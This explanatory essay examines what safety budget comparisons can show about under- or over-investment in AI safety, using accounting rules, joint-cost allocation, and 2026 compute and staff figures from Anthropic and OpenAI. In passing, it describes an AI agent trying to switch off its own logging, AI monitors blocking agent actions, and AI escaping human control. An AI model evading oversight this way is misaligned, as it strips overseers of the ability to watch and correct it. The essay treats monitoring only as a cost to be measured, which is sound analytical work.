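# What budget comparisons can and cannot show about under- or over-investment in AI safety

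## What it means to spend too little or too much on AI safety

AI safety spending is the money, staff time and computing power that companies, governments and donors put into keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. To judge whether this is enough, people usually compare it with something larger, such as a company's payroll, its revenue or a country's GDP. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) compared staff numbers in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. She compared 373 full-time safety workers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI with the companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000, which is roughly one employee in thirty.

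Olson took the count of one in thirty to suggest "a disturbing imbalance", with safety roles looking negligible next to the money that goes into more powerful systems. She may be right, but the headcount alone doesn't show it. We would also need to know how much harm another safety researcher would prevent and what that person would otherwise be doing.

### Small, too small, and the next dollar

Three claims tend to travel together in this debate:

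- Safety spending is small beside some other sum.
- Safety spending is smaller than it should be.
- The next dollar would do more good on safety than in its best other use.

Under-investment in AI safety means that spending is lower than it should be, or that the next dollar would do more good on safety than elsewhere. A small budget doesn't establish either. A household spends far less on door locks than on food and may still have all the locks it needs. A large share of a budget doesn't show that spending is sufficient either, since a town on a flood plain could put half its budget into levees and still build them a metre too low.

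Olson's column in Mint happens to contain an illustration. A core team of roughly a dozen people, in a workforce of about 4,000, did most of the DeepMind work on protein folding that earned the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a Nobel Prize for chemistry in 2024. Three workers in a thousand were enough for that. (Whether twice as many would have got there sooner is a separate question, and the ratio does not help with it.)

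Ratios also change for reasons that have little to do with safety. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to about 8,000 by the end of the year, with the new hires largely in product development, engineering, research and sales. If OpenAI carried out that plan and kept the same number of safety staff, their share of employees would fall by more than two fifths. How worrying that is depends on what the new employees do. A thousand extra salespeople for the same models would probably add less danger than a thousand people making the models more capable, but either group would lower the safety share by the same amount.

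When a budget is too small, the next dollar would usually do more good there than elsewhere. The two conditions are equivalent if each added dollar does a little less good than the one before. The connection breaks when work is useful only after a large sum has been spent, as with a bridge that can't be used until it is finished. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of insurance as a way to regulate AI developers, describes AI safety research as having fixed, upfront costs. Where such costs are high, one more dollar may achieve nothing even though another hundred million dollars would be well spent.

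A claim about how much should be spent on AI safety can also rest on something other than the good the money would do, such as a promise. According to the column in Mint, OpenAI promised in 2023 to use 20% of its computing power on safety research when it announced a new "Superalignment" team, and the team was gone within a year. A critic can hold the company to that promise without estimating what the computing power would have achieved.

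### Benefit and cost at the margin

*Safety research* is work meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether through misuse or by acting against their developers' intentions. *Capability research* is work meant to make AI systems able to do more. *Safety spending* covers safety research plus whatever testing, safeguards, monitoring and security a given count includes, so two people can honestly count the same company's safety spending and get different totals. *Compute* is the use of AI chips, measured in chip-hours or in money. It is the largest cost for *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable models, and a chip-hour used for one project is not available for another.

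The *average benefit* of safety spending is the total value of the harm it has avoided, divided by the amount spent. The *marginal benefit* is the value of the harm that the next unit of spending would avoid. Someone with nine smoke alarms at home has had decent value from them on average, mostly because of the first two, but would gain almost nothing from a tenth. Praise for a safety team's past results and complaints that a team has little to show for its money are both about average benefit. Neither establishes what additional spending would achieve, because a team with a fine record may have run out of good projects, while one with a poor record may have spent its first years building tools that make its next project cost less.

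The *marginal cost* of safety spending is the value the next unit would have had in its best other use. Economists call this an *opportunity cost*. For example, the opportunity cost of working late is the evening you would have had at home. For compute, the alternatives are fairly concrete. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) treats extra safety compute as coming either from customers, who then get less service, or from capability research.

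Moving staff to safety work also has an opportunity cost, which is the work they would otherwise have done. In November 2026 Anthropic said that it was moving more than 100 additional employees to projects on alignment (getting a model's behaviour to fit human values), security, monitoring and safeguards. It also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work*. Moving people between teams need not increase the payroll, so a comparison of salaries would miss most of what Anthropic gave up. The postponement had a cost too. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei wrote of "costly delays" in launching models.

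Time taken from capability research is a loss to Anthropic, but whether the public also loses is harder to say. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that capabilities had to advance more slowly so that prevention could keep up. If he is right, taking time from capability research partly benefits everyone else. But he also writes in the essay that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and if those cures are delayed, some patients will die before they arrive.

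### Too little for whom

Whether something is a cost, and how large it is, can depend on whose interests are counted. The *private optimum* is the safety budget that best serves the developer's own interests. The *social optimum* is the budget at which marginal benefit equals marginal cost, counting the benefits and costs to everyone affected. Similarly, a shopkeeper may serve his own interests by clearing just enough snow for customers to reach the door, although people walking past would like him to clear it as far as the corner.

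Anyone who calls a budget too small therefore has to say who is spending, what the money is for and which people count. Anthropic, whose shares began trading in November 2026, warned in a filing to investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue, according to the blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. If a developer's managers add safety work until one more dollar would lose more in sales than it would save by preventing lawsuits and keeping customers, the budget is right for a shareholder who cares only about returns. It is still too low for a patient whose hospital goes offline in a cyberattack carried out with that developer's model, because the patient's loss may never reach the company's books. The two can disagree about the budget without either having miscalculated, because they count different losses.

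The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives general reasons to expect such a gap. Companies have weaker incentives to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. Its example is non-consensual intimate imagery, where the victims suffer psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do. It argues that a company that produces a test captures only a fraction of a sound test's value to society, and so invests less in making it sound than society would want.

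These are reasons to expect a shortfall, but they do not measure one. Private spending also need not be too low by every standard. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one company provides a language model and several competing firms build products on it. Competition generally leads the product firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, while the model provider may invest less than would maximise either the industry's profit or overall welfare. An industry association could therefore be right that the product firms spend too much for the industry's profit, but judging whether they spend too much for the public requires a separate comparison based on welfare.

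A developer may also want things other than profit. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, but if it is accurate, the budget that serves Anthropic's aims is higher than the one that would maximise its profit, though it could still be lower than the social optimum. The stock market provides little evidence of how much shareholders minded these sacrifices. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic's share price rose about 7% on the morning when the training delay made headlines, and its author reads this as a sign that investors did not see the six-week delay as a cost. But an index provider was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces index funds to buy, and the author concedes that he cannot separate the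 two effects.

Whether spending is too low or too high depends partly on who is spending, even when everyone agrees on the objective. Suppose a safety project is well worth doing, but a company would pay for it anyway. A donor who pays for it first has mostly saved the company money, so the donor has spent too much on the project even though it was worth doing.

### Who makes the claims, and on what grounds

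Some people infer under-investment by combining a budget comparison with the premise that spending should match beliefs about danger. Lee's open letter, *The AI Belief-Consistency Letter*, compares $0.1 billion of US spending on AI safety with a military budget of about $800 billion. It argues that concern about foreign invasion has fallen over the last century while concern about artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) has risen over the last decade, so budgets that barely change no longer match beliefs. This argument is better than the ratio alone, but it leaves out what the money would buy. A government can fear two dangers equally and still have far more useful work to fund on one of them.

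Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, weighs the costs and benefits of safety spending. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones considers two ways AI could kill everyone, by putting a weapon such as an engineered virus into the wrong hands or by escaping human control, and asks how much money to divert from the AI race to safety research. His numbers are very large, though he says he cannot give the exact right one. Such an estimate addresses under-investment directly, but it is only as good as its inputs, especially the probability of catastrophe and how much spending lowers it.

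Other arguments start from how research markets work. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that exploratory safety research is probably in short supply, because its costs come early and its results also benefit firms that did not pay for them. The paper explicitly presents this as a suspicion drawn from theory. The claim is also narrower than "AI safety is underfunded", since it concerns only exploratory work, and the paper leaves open how much of that work will be needed compared with gradual refinement of existing methods.

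Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. This is decent evidence that people who know the technology would move resources toward safety research, but Alexander does not report how much they would move or what should get less as a result.

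To claim over-investment is to say that some of the money now going to safety would do more good elsewhere. One argument for this is that nobody has established the danger. The blog post *Shouldn’t we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* accuses the AGI safety community of setting out to prevent a catastrophe before finding out whether the threat is real, and of having formed its beliefs outside normal science. The post favors funding academic investigation of that question over typical safety projects, so the dispute is as much about where the money goes as about the total. The survey partly answers the accusation by showing that the worry is not confined to one community, but a widely shared probability estimate is still an opinion. People who think a 10% chance of disaster is a reasonable guess will want to spend before the question is settled, while those who think the figure is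 unsupported will want to wait for proof.

Another reason to think too much is spent on AI safety is that safety efforts may themselves do harm. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) argues that fear of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is driving decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer hands. Those decisions may cost very little, so the criticism could be sound and still not apply to most safety spending. It would apply to a budget to the extent that the money pays for those decisions.

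Some critics in debates about charitable giving accept that AI is dangerous but object to the opportunity cost of spending on AI safety. They argue that the same donations could go to nuclear disarmament, or to health programmes in poor countries that can save a life for a few thousand dollars.

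## Which costs count as safety spending

Both sides in this debate need a figure for what a developer spends on safety, and a company's accounts don't contain one. Accountants sort costs either by *function*, which is the activity they support, such as research, sales or running the service that customers use, or by *nature*, which is what the company paid for, such as staff, electricity or rented computing. Neither method separates safety from other work. If one researcher tests whether a model can help design a virus and another trains the same model to be better at biology, both salaries are research costs by function and staff costs by nature.

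### What accounting rules require

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, which writes the accounting rules for US companies, requires them to record nearly all research and development as an expense in the year they do the work, and to disclose the total. Work counts as research and development if it seeks new knowledge or uses such knowledge to create a new or significantly improved product, whether or not the work is meant to prevent harm.

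Routine testing of a product in commercial production falls outside the definition of research spending. This affects AI developers because they test models both before and after release. Testing an unreleased model for dangerous behaviour would normally be a research cost. If the company runs the same test every week on a model it already sells, the test may well count as a cost of providing the service instead. Its research spending would then look smaller even though it was doing just as much testing.

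The international standard, IAS 38, also treats research as an immediate expense. But once a development project meets certain conditions, including technical feasibility and a probable economic benefit, the company has to record further development spending as an asset and spread the cost over later years. Two developers could therefore pay for identical safety features in the same year and report different expenses. IAS 38 also requires companies to report only their total research and development expense, not a breakdown by purpose.

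A new US rule will require public companies to break down their main expense lines in a note to the accounts for financial years that begin after 15 December 2026. They must show how much of each line went on items including employee pay, inventory, depreciation and the amortisation of intangible assets, and describe the rest in words. Readers will see how much of an AI developer's research expense is pay, but not what those employees worked on.

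The note may include even less detail about compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), a guide to the research institute's estimates of who uses the world's AI chips, cloud companies own virtually all the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use. Rented computing isn't one of the categories in the new rule. Unless a company has to treat its contracts as leases, most of its spending on compute, its largest cost, could be among the expenses that it only describes in words.

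Even the total that safety spending is compared with depends on bookkeeping. When a cloud company sells access to Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue and pays for the computing. Before 2026, OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue from comparable sales and didn't pay for the computing. Epoch AI follows each company's own treatment and thinks that doing so may change its compute estimates by around 10–25%. If a safety team uses 4 out of 100 units of compute, its share is 4%. Counting another 25 units run by a cloud partner would lower that share to 3.2%, even though the team uses the same amount of compute.

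### Work that serves two purposes

A company could voluntarily add a safety line to its accounts. It would then have to decide which costs to include, and much of the relevant work also has a commercial use.

Alignment training is probably the hardest cost to classify. Developers commonly train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it better at both following instructions and refusing to help build a weapon. Developers would want most of this training even if nobody worried about weapons, because a chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

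Evaluations, meaning tests of what a model can do and how it behaves, have a similar problem. A test of whether a model can break into computer systems helps a developer decide which safeguards it needs before release. The same result tells the capability researchers how well their latest training method worked. Interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model, may help people detect that a model is deceiving them, but it may also show engineers why a training run is going badly and so speed up their work. (What these capability spillovers cost society is a separate matter from where an accountant puts the expense.)

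Misuse classifiers are easier to place because they have little use besides safety. These programs screen requests and answers for dangerous content, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. They are a running cost, so they belong in a count of safety spending that includes safeguards, but not in a count of safety research.

Monitoring AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, serves both safety and commercial purposes. A monitor that catches an agent trying to switch off its own logging can also catch one about to delete a customer's database by mistake, which any company selling agents would want to prevent. Information security also serves both purposes. It keeps thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards, but it also protects trade secrets, and a developer with a completely harmless model would still pay for much of it.

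Anthropic grouped security and monitoring with alignment when it announced its staff moves in November. This grouping is reasonable, but it gives a larger total than a count of alignment researchers would. One could narrow the total by counting only what the company would stop buying if its models couldn't cause serious harm. This would exclude ordinary office security, but it would require an estimate of what the company would have spent in that case.

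### Joint costs

A *joint cost* is one expense that serves two purposes at once. Suppose a training run costs $10 million and makes a model both more helpful and safer. A run that only made it more helpful would have cost $9 million, and one that only made it safer would have cost $6 million. An accountant could calculate the safety part in several ways:

- Start with the helpful-only run and charge safety for the extra cost, which gives $1 million.
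- Start with the safety-only run and charge helpfulness for the extra cost, which leaves $6 million for safety.
- Take the average of those two results, which gives $3.5 million.
- Divide the $10 million in proportion to what the two separate runs would have cost, which gives $4 million.

All four methods account for the full $10 million, and each has some merit. More data about the training run wouldn't show which is correct, because the accountants already agree on what the run cost and what it did.

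The accounting scholar Arthur Thomas made this argument about accounting in general in *The Allocation Problem in Financial Accounting Theory* (1969) and in a 1974 sequel. He required an allocation to divide the whole amount, give a single answer, and be defensible against every rival method. Allocations of joint costs usually fail the last test. Thomas called such allocations "incorrigible", meaning that no observation could confirm or refute them.

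Some numbers in the example aren't arbitrary, even under Thomas's argument. The company would save $1 million by dropping the safety goal and keeping the helpful model, and someone deciding whether to drop it would want to know that. But the $1 million isn't the "true" safety part of the $10 million. Dropping helpfulness instead would save $4 million, and the two savings together account for only half of the cost.

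A convention can be useful without being uniquely right. If a company announces its rule and applies it every year, readers can at least see whether safety spending is rising or falling. I think this partly answers Thomas, but it fails when the amount of dual-purpose work changes.

Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in one year, including 4 on pure safety work and 10 on dual-purpose work. The next year it uses 150 units, including 5 on pure safety work and 30 on dual-purpose work. If it counts only pure safety work, the safety share falls from 4% to 3.3%. If it also counts all dual-purpose work, the share rises from 14% to 23%. Whether the share rises or falls therefore depends on the counting rule, even if the developer publishes its rule and keeps it the same in both years.

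A fixed convention is still much better than one that changes every year, and a sharp fall in pure safety work would be worth knowing about. The company could avoid most of the problem by reporting dual-purpose work on a separate line. Readers could then calculate the safety share with and without that work, and a trend that appeared in both calculations would be more believable. Comparing companies is harder because each may define dual-purpose work differently.

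### One table, several safety shares

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) is the most detailed proposal for sorting a developer's compute. Dean and Larsen want to slow AI progress by moving compute away from capability research, so they need categories that stop companies from presenting capability research as something else. They therefore count work as capability work if it has "any positive capabilities effects", even when it also improves safety. Most of the dual-purpose work described above would count as capability work under this rule.

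In their example, serving customers takes 19% of a developer's compute, misuse classifiers 4%, capability research 64%, other research 4% and idle chips 7%. Another 2% is customer use that the company feeds back into training. (The figures add up to 100% only if this 2% is separate from the 19%.) The example supports several different "safety shares":

| Counted as safety | Compared with | Share |
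|---|---|---|
| Other research | Capability research and other research | 5.9% |
| Other research | All compute | 4% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute | 8% |
| Other research and classifiers | All compute except idle chips | 8.6% |

None of these shares exactly measures safety work. Dean and Larsen define the "other research" category by its minimal effect on capabilities, so it can include research unrelated to safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) discuss excluding both narrow safety work and narrow product development from the capability total. In the example, other research uses 4% of all compute. If half of it were product development, safety research in that category would use only 2%. But if an eighth of the capability research were dual-purpose safety work, counting it would add 8 percentage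 points. The safety share could therefore be lower or higher than 4%.

Westover and Sheffield think the boundary between capability work and other work is too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and they would rather wrongly count harmless work as capability work than miss capability work. They also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. This makes sense for a limit on capability research but not for a safety budget, because a security team or a group of theorists may cost a lot in salaries while using hardly any compute.

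The shares can also rise sharply without a matching increase in safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the version of the proposal posted on the AI Futures Project blog, shows the same example after a shift away from capability research, which now takes 19% of compute. Other research has nearly tripled, from 4% to 11% of compute, but its share of research compute has risen about sixfold, from 6% to 37%, because capability research has shrunk. Classifiers have also risen from 4% to 11%, in line with customer use, which has gone from 19% to 51%. Most of that increase could be compute used to screen more traffic.

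The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, suggests a way to avoid much of the sorting. It argues that most research will probably mix safety and capability work, and that a regulator probably couldn't separate them. Companies would instead have to publish the code and results from any compute they count towards a safety minimum, with limited exceptions. A company that used this compute for capability research would have less reason to do so, because it would pay the full cost and share the benefits with its competitors.

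The AI Futures Project acknowledges that if researchers have to publish their work, they might avoid using the company's best models and code in experiments so as not to reveal them. Their results could then be less relevant to the systems that matter most. The group also describes an alternative in which auditors check that the work is safety research and estimate how much the company would gain from any capability insights. Readers would then have an estimate of the spillover without anyone having to divide up the cost, though it would depend heavily on the auditors' judgement.

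### Disclosure and audit

To produce such a table, Dean and Larsen want a developer to log every job that runs on its chips, including who started it and which type of chip it used. The company would convert use of the different chips into a common unit and have AI and human reviewers sort the jobs. It would then publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its conversion ratios, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve.

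The report would also describe perhaps 30 projects from outside capability research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they used. If all 30 were correctly classified, it would be unlikely (about a 5% chance or less) that more than a tenth of the compute in that group was misclassified. But the sample could reveal only capability work that the company had counted as something else. It would miss any safety research within the 64% counted as capability research, so it would do little to correct an underestimate of safety work.

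Dean and Larsen suggest first publishing the figures in the safety frameworks that large developers release under SB 53, a California law, and later moving them to a place where false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures. A third-party auditor would verify them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, divides the auditor's task into two checks: that the compute it can see matches the company's claims, and that the company has no other compute. He considers public disclosure desirable but less necessary than the audit. Outsiders, however, need the published figures to judge a safety budget.

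Companies could still misreport their figures, deliberately or by mistake. Dean and Larsen think extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to get around the system. If this means 6% of all compute, readers could tell whether capability research takes 64% or 20%, but not whether a 4% category had doubled or disappeared.

### The European Union's climate budget

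The European Union's climate spending shows how large labelling errors can become in a public budget. The European Commission counted 100% of a payment as climate spending if climate was its main purpose, 40% if climate was a significant purpose, and nothing otherwise. The 40% weight is a convention for dividing joint costs. Using this method, the Commission reported spending €216 billion on climate action between 2014 and 2020, or 20.1% of the EU budget, against a target of 20%.

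The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's finances, reviewed the figure in a 2022 report on climate spending in that budget. It concluded that the total was at least €72 billion too high, a third of the reported amount, and that the real share was probably around 13%. More than 80% of the overstatement came from agriculture, where the auditors thought payments did much less for the climate than the Commission's climate weights implied.

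This qualifies Thomas's argument, because some allocations are plainly wrong even though many may be defensible. The auditors couldn't prove that a farm payment was exactly 40% or 15% about climate, but they could conclude from evidence of its likely effects that the weight was too generous. An auditor who wanted to similarly judge a developer that had promised a fifth of its compute to safety would need to see the records of its dual-purpose training runs, where a generous label could add the most to the safety total.

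## What AI developers' published figures show

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published several figures related to their safety spending. Anthropic disclosed its costs in a share prospectus and estimated how much of its research compute went to safety in one week of July. OpenAI gave a figure for the compute that a new monitoring system uses. None of these figures is a complete safety budget, and each has a different denominator.

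### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* reports that in the first half of the year the company had revenue of $16,286 million and spent $8,945 million on compute and infrastructure, its largest cost.

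Anthropic's compute bill overlaps with its research spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* describes the company's three main costs: running its model, Claude, for paying customers; research and development; and sales and marketing. All three include compute. Research and development is mostly compute, so adding the compute bill to the research budget would count much of the same spending twice.

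Tom's Hardware also tried to break the bill down by use. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, and the outlet estimates that free access to Claude cost at most $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Anthropic says all its work draws on one common pool of compute but doesn't explain how it divides that pool.

None of Anthropic's three main cost lines is specifically for safety. An alignment researcher's pay and chips would presumably count as research and development, as would those of someone training the next model. A classifier that screens paying customers' requests would more naturally count as a cost of serving those customers. Even exact figures for all three lines would therefore not show how much Anthropic spends on safety.

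People will compare safety estimates with these sums anyway, and some of the sums change very fast. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew about 14-fold while its compute bill grew less than fourfold. If safety work had taken 4% of compute in both periods, spending on safety compute would have risen from $93 million to $358 million but fallen from 8% to 2.2% of revenue. A critic and the company could therefore give opposite accounts of the same spending, both accurate.

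The choice of quarter also affects the comparison. Kahawatungu puts second-quarter revenue at $11.56 billion, which leaves about $4.73 billion for the first quarter. If a safety budget had stayed the same in dollars, its share of revenue would have fallen by 59% from the first quarter to the second.

Losses are an even worse basis for comparison. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the half-year, but according to Financial Express, $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge that arose because convertible notes and similar instruments gained value as the company's valuation rose. The operating loss was $693 million. Ratios of safety spending to "Anthropic's losses" could therefore differ by a factor of more than a hundred, depending on which loss is used.

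The largest available figure is Anthropic's commitments to future compute spending, which Tom's Hardware puts at roughly $800 billion and Kahawatungu, adding up the named contracts, puts at about $637 billion. Half a year's safety spending will look tiny next to either total because the commitments run over many years. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, nearly six times the present annual rate of compute spending. If the total compute bill grew that much, safety work would need nearly six times its present compute budget to keep its share.

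According to the filing, Anthropic will also give 5% of its shares to an "Anthropic Public Benefit Fund", a gift that readers could mistake for safety spending. The gift would be worth $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion, which NBC News had reported as possible. Public benefit covers much more than AI safety, so only the part that the fund spends on safety work belongs in a safety total.

Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so a shortage of cash probably isn't limiting its safety research. A shortage of chips might be, since the company says in the filing that customer demand has consistently exceeded its available compute. This is a good reason to look at how it divides its chips as well as its money.

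### One week of research compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that AI companies measure how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well they oversee their AI agents, and how they allocate compute. Anthropic says it included compute allocation because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Outsiders can check how many chips a company runs more easily than how much effort its researchers put into safety.

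Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety work in a sample week, 13 to 20 July, according to Soni's Reuters report *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations, according to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026).

The denominator is research compute, so it excludes the chips that serve customers. We can get a rough share of all compute by combining the snapshot with the prospectus. If 6% of the $5.93 billion for training, research and internal use went to safety, that would be about $356 million over six months. The same $356 million gives quite different shares depending on the comparison:

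| Compared with | First half of 2026 | Safety compute's share |
|---|---|---|
| Training, research and internal use | $5.93 billion | 6% |
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 4% |
| Revenue | $16.29 billion | 2.2% |
| All operating costs | $16.98 billion | 2.1% |

Operating costs here are revenue plus the operating loss. The $356 million is a crude estimate. It applies a share from one week in July to the six months before July. It treats Anthropic's research compute as the same as the category Tom's Hardware estimated, which includes any internal use of Claude. It also assumes that safety researchers use chips of average cost, which may be wrong at a company that runs four makes of chip, and it leaves out salaries.

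One week is a small sample when research compute comes in bursts. Suppose safety teams use 6 units of compute every week. In a week with a large training run, capability research uses 94 units and the safety share is 6%. In a quieter week, capability research uses 54 units and the safety share is 10%, though the safety teams have done the same work. Figures for several consecutive weeks would show how much the share varies.

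Anthropic called its estimate conservative because, when compute advanced safety and capabilities equally, it counted that compute as capability work. This is reasonable, since counting some of that compute as safety would raise the share. But Dean and Larsen use a stricter rule, under which any benefit to capabilities makes a project capability work. Applied to the same jobs, their rule would probably give Anthropic a safety share of 6% or less.

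Dean and Larsen's own illustration of what a disclosure could look like allocates 5.9% of research compute, and 4% of all compute, to research outside the capability category. These shares almost exactly match those in the table above, but they don't confirm Anthropic's figure, because the example was published two months after Anthropic's snapshot and isn't a second measurement.

Compute also misses much of the work in safety research. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic notes that some safety research depends more on human expertise than on computing power. A 6% safety share of research compute could therefore coincide with a larger share of researchers' time, so estimating effort requires both numbers.

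### The disputed 12%

Anthropic's post contained a second figure, 12%, and the press gave three different accounts of it. Soni reported that safety's share of compute rose to 12% for research carried out by AI. Ghaffary wrote in Bloomberg's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that 6 to 12% of the company's computing resources went toward "safety monitoring", depending on the type of research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* gave 12% as the share of research compute that AI-driven research used, not the share used for safety.

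Soni's version is probably right. Infobae and Business Today both read the figure the same way, and Ghaffary's range also makes sense only if 12% is a safety share for one type of research. Because these reporters were all describing the same post, their agreement is decent evidence of what Anthropic meant, but not of whether it measured correctly. EconoTimes has one point in its favor, since it reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and a figure for their present share would have been useful in that discussion.

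Bloomberg's wording changes the meaning in two ways. "Computing resources" suggests all of Anthropic's compute, including what serves customers, but the 6% covers only research. Bloomberg also uses the term "safety monitoring", which suggests watching models in use, although Infobae's examples are research and testing. Those examples may not be a full list, so the 6% could include some monitoring, but "monitoring" probably doesn't describe all of it.

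If Soni's version is right, research carried out by AI can't have used more than about half of Anthropic's research compute, because 12% of anything much larger would exceed the 6% that went to safety overall. If it used a quarter, safety would have taken 12% of that quarter and 4% of the rest.

Safety's higher share of AI-run research may arise because large training runs fall mostly outside that category and make safety a smaller share of the rest, rather than because Anthropic gives safety a higher priority in AI-run research. The difference could also produce a misleading trend. Suppose AI-run research grew from a quarter to half of research compute while safety kept 12% of that part and 4% of the rest. Safety's overall share would rise from 6% to 8%, although neither part had become more focused on safety.

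### OpenAI's monitoring overhead

OpenAI's best-known recent figure covers only monitoring. In August 2026, the company announced a new monitoring system for its riskiest work that adds about 20% to the compute cost of the work it covers, according to *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI said it wouldn't bill customers for the extra compute.

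The figure is relative to the compute used by the work the system covers, so monitoring's share of OpenAI's total compute depends on how much work that is. If OpenAI used 100 units of compute before monitoring and the system covers 10 of them, it adds 2 units, which is about 2% of the new total of 102. If it covers 50 units, it adds 10, or about 9% of the new total. If it covered all 100, it would add 20, or about 17% of the new total. The figure is easily mistaken for a fifth of OpenAI's total compute, especially since the company promised that share to safety research in 2023.

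Bloomberg's version of the Anthropic figure and this OpenAI figure don't show whether OpenAI uses more or less of its compute for monitoring than Anthropic does. The Anthropic figure mostly describes safety research, and the OpenAI figure is the extra compute that monitoring adds to an unspecified part of the company's work. A reader therefore can't conclude from the two figures that OpenAI uses two or three times as much of its compute for monitoring as Anthropic does.

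Anthropic's figures on its own monitoring describe activity, not cost, so they don't help compare budgets. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and a monitor screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000. A separate system reviewed the agents' records afterwards, and Business Today reports that about 50 high-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

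A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor misses much of their misbehavior. The rate also doesn't show how much the monitoring costs. A monitor that uses a large model to check every action might cost nearly as much to run as the agents, while a small classifier might cost very little.

The 20% also excludes other steps OpenAI took at the time. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release, and used the time to strengthen its research systems and test them for weaknesses. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The delay may have cost more than the monitoring, but it wouldn't appear in a count of safety compute. It could still raise safety's share of compute, because less capability training reduces the total.

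### Staff

Staff figures capture some of the work that compute figures miss. Olson's headcount for four companies puts about 3.4% of employees in safety, but the total includes salespeople, lawyers and all other staff. If only a third of those employees worked in research or engineering, and all the safety workers were among them, safety would account for about a tenth of that group. Comparing 3.4% of all staff with Anthropic's 6% of research compute therefore does not show that safety teams are short of people but well supplied with chips.

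Any such count also depends on who qualifies as a safety worker. Olson counted full-time safety workers, which would leave out people who spend half their week on safety. But even if the count missed as many people as it included, the share would still be below 7%.

Anthropic said in November that it was moving more than 100 employees to safety projects. That is equal to more than a quarter of the safety workers Olson counted at all four companies together. Some of the transferred employees went to security, monitoring and safeguards, though, and a count restricted to safety researchers would leave them out. To know how much Anthropic's safety staff grew, we would also need to know how many people were already doing the same kinds of work, since adding 100 people would double a group of 100 but expand a group of 500 by only a fifth.

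Such an announcement also gives no end date. If the employees return to their old projects when training of the next model begins in January, the extra effort will have lasted about two months. A December headcount would then overstate Anthropic's safety staff for the following year, and a February headcount would not show the increase at all.

### What these figures can be used for

The published figures can establish an order of magnitude. Under Anthropic's counting rule, safety's share of research compute was in single digits in the week it sampled. Someone who believed the true share was a fifth would have to show that Anthropic had counted another 14% of research compute as capability research when it was really safety work. This is possible, because a lot of training may serve both purposes, and someone could check it against the company's records.

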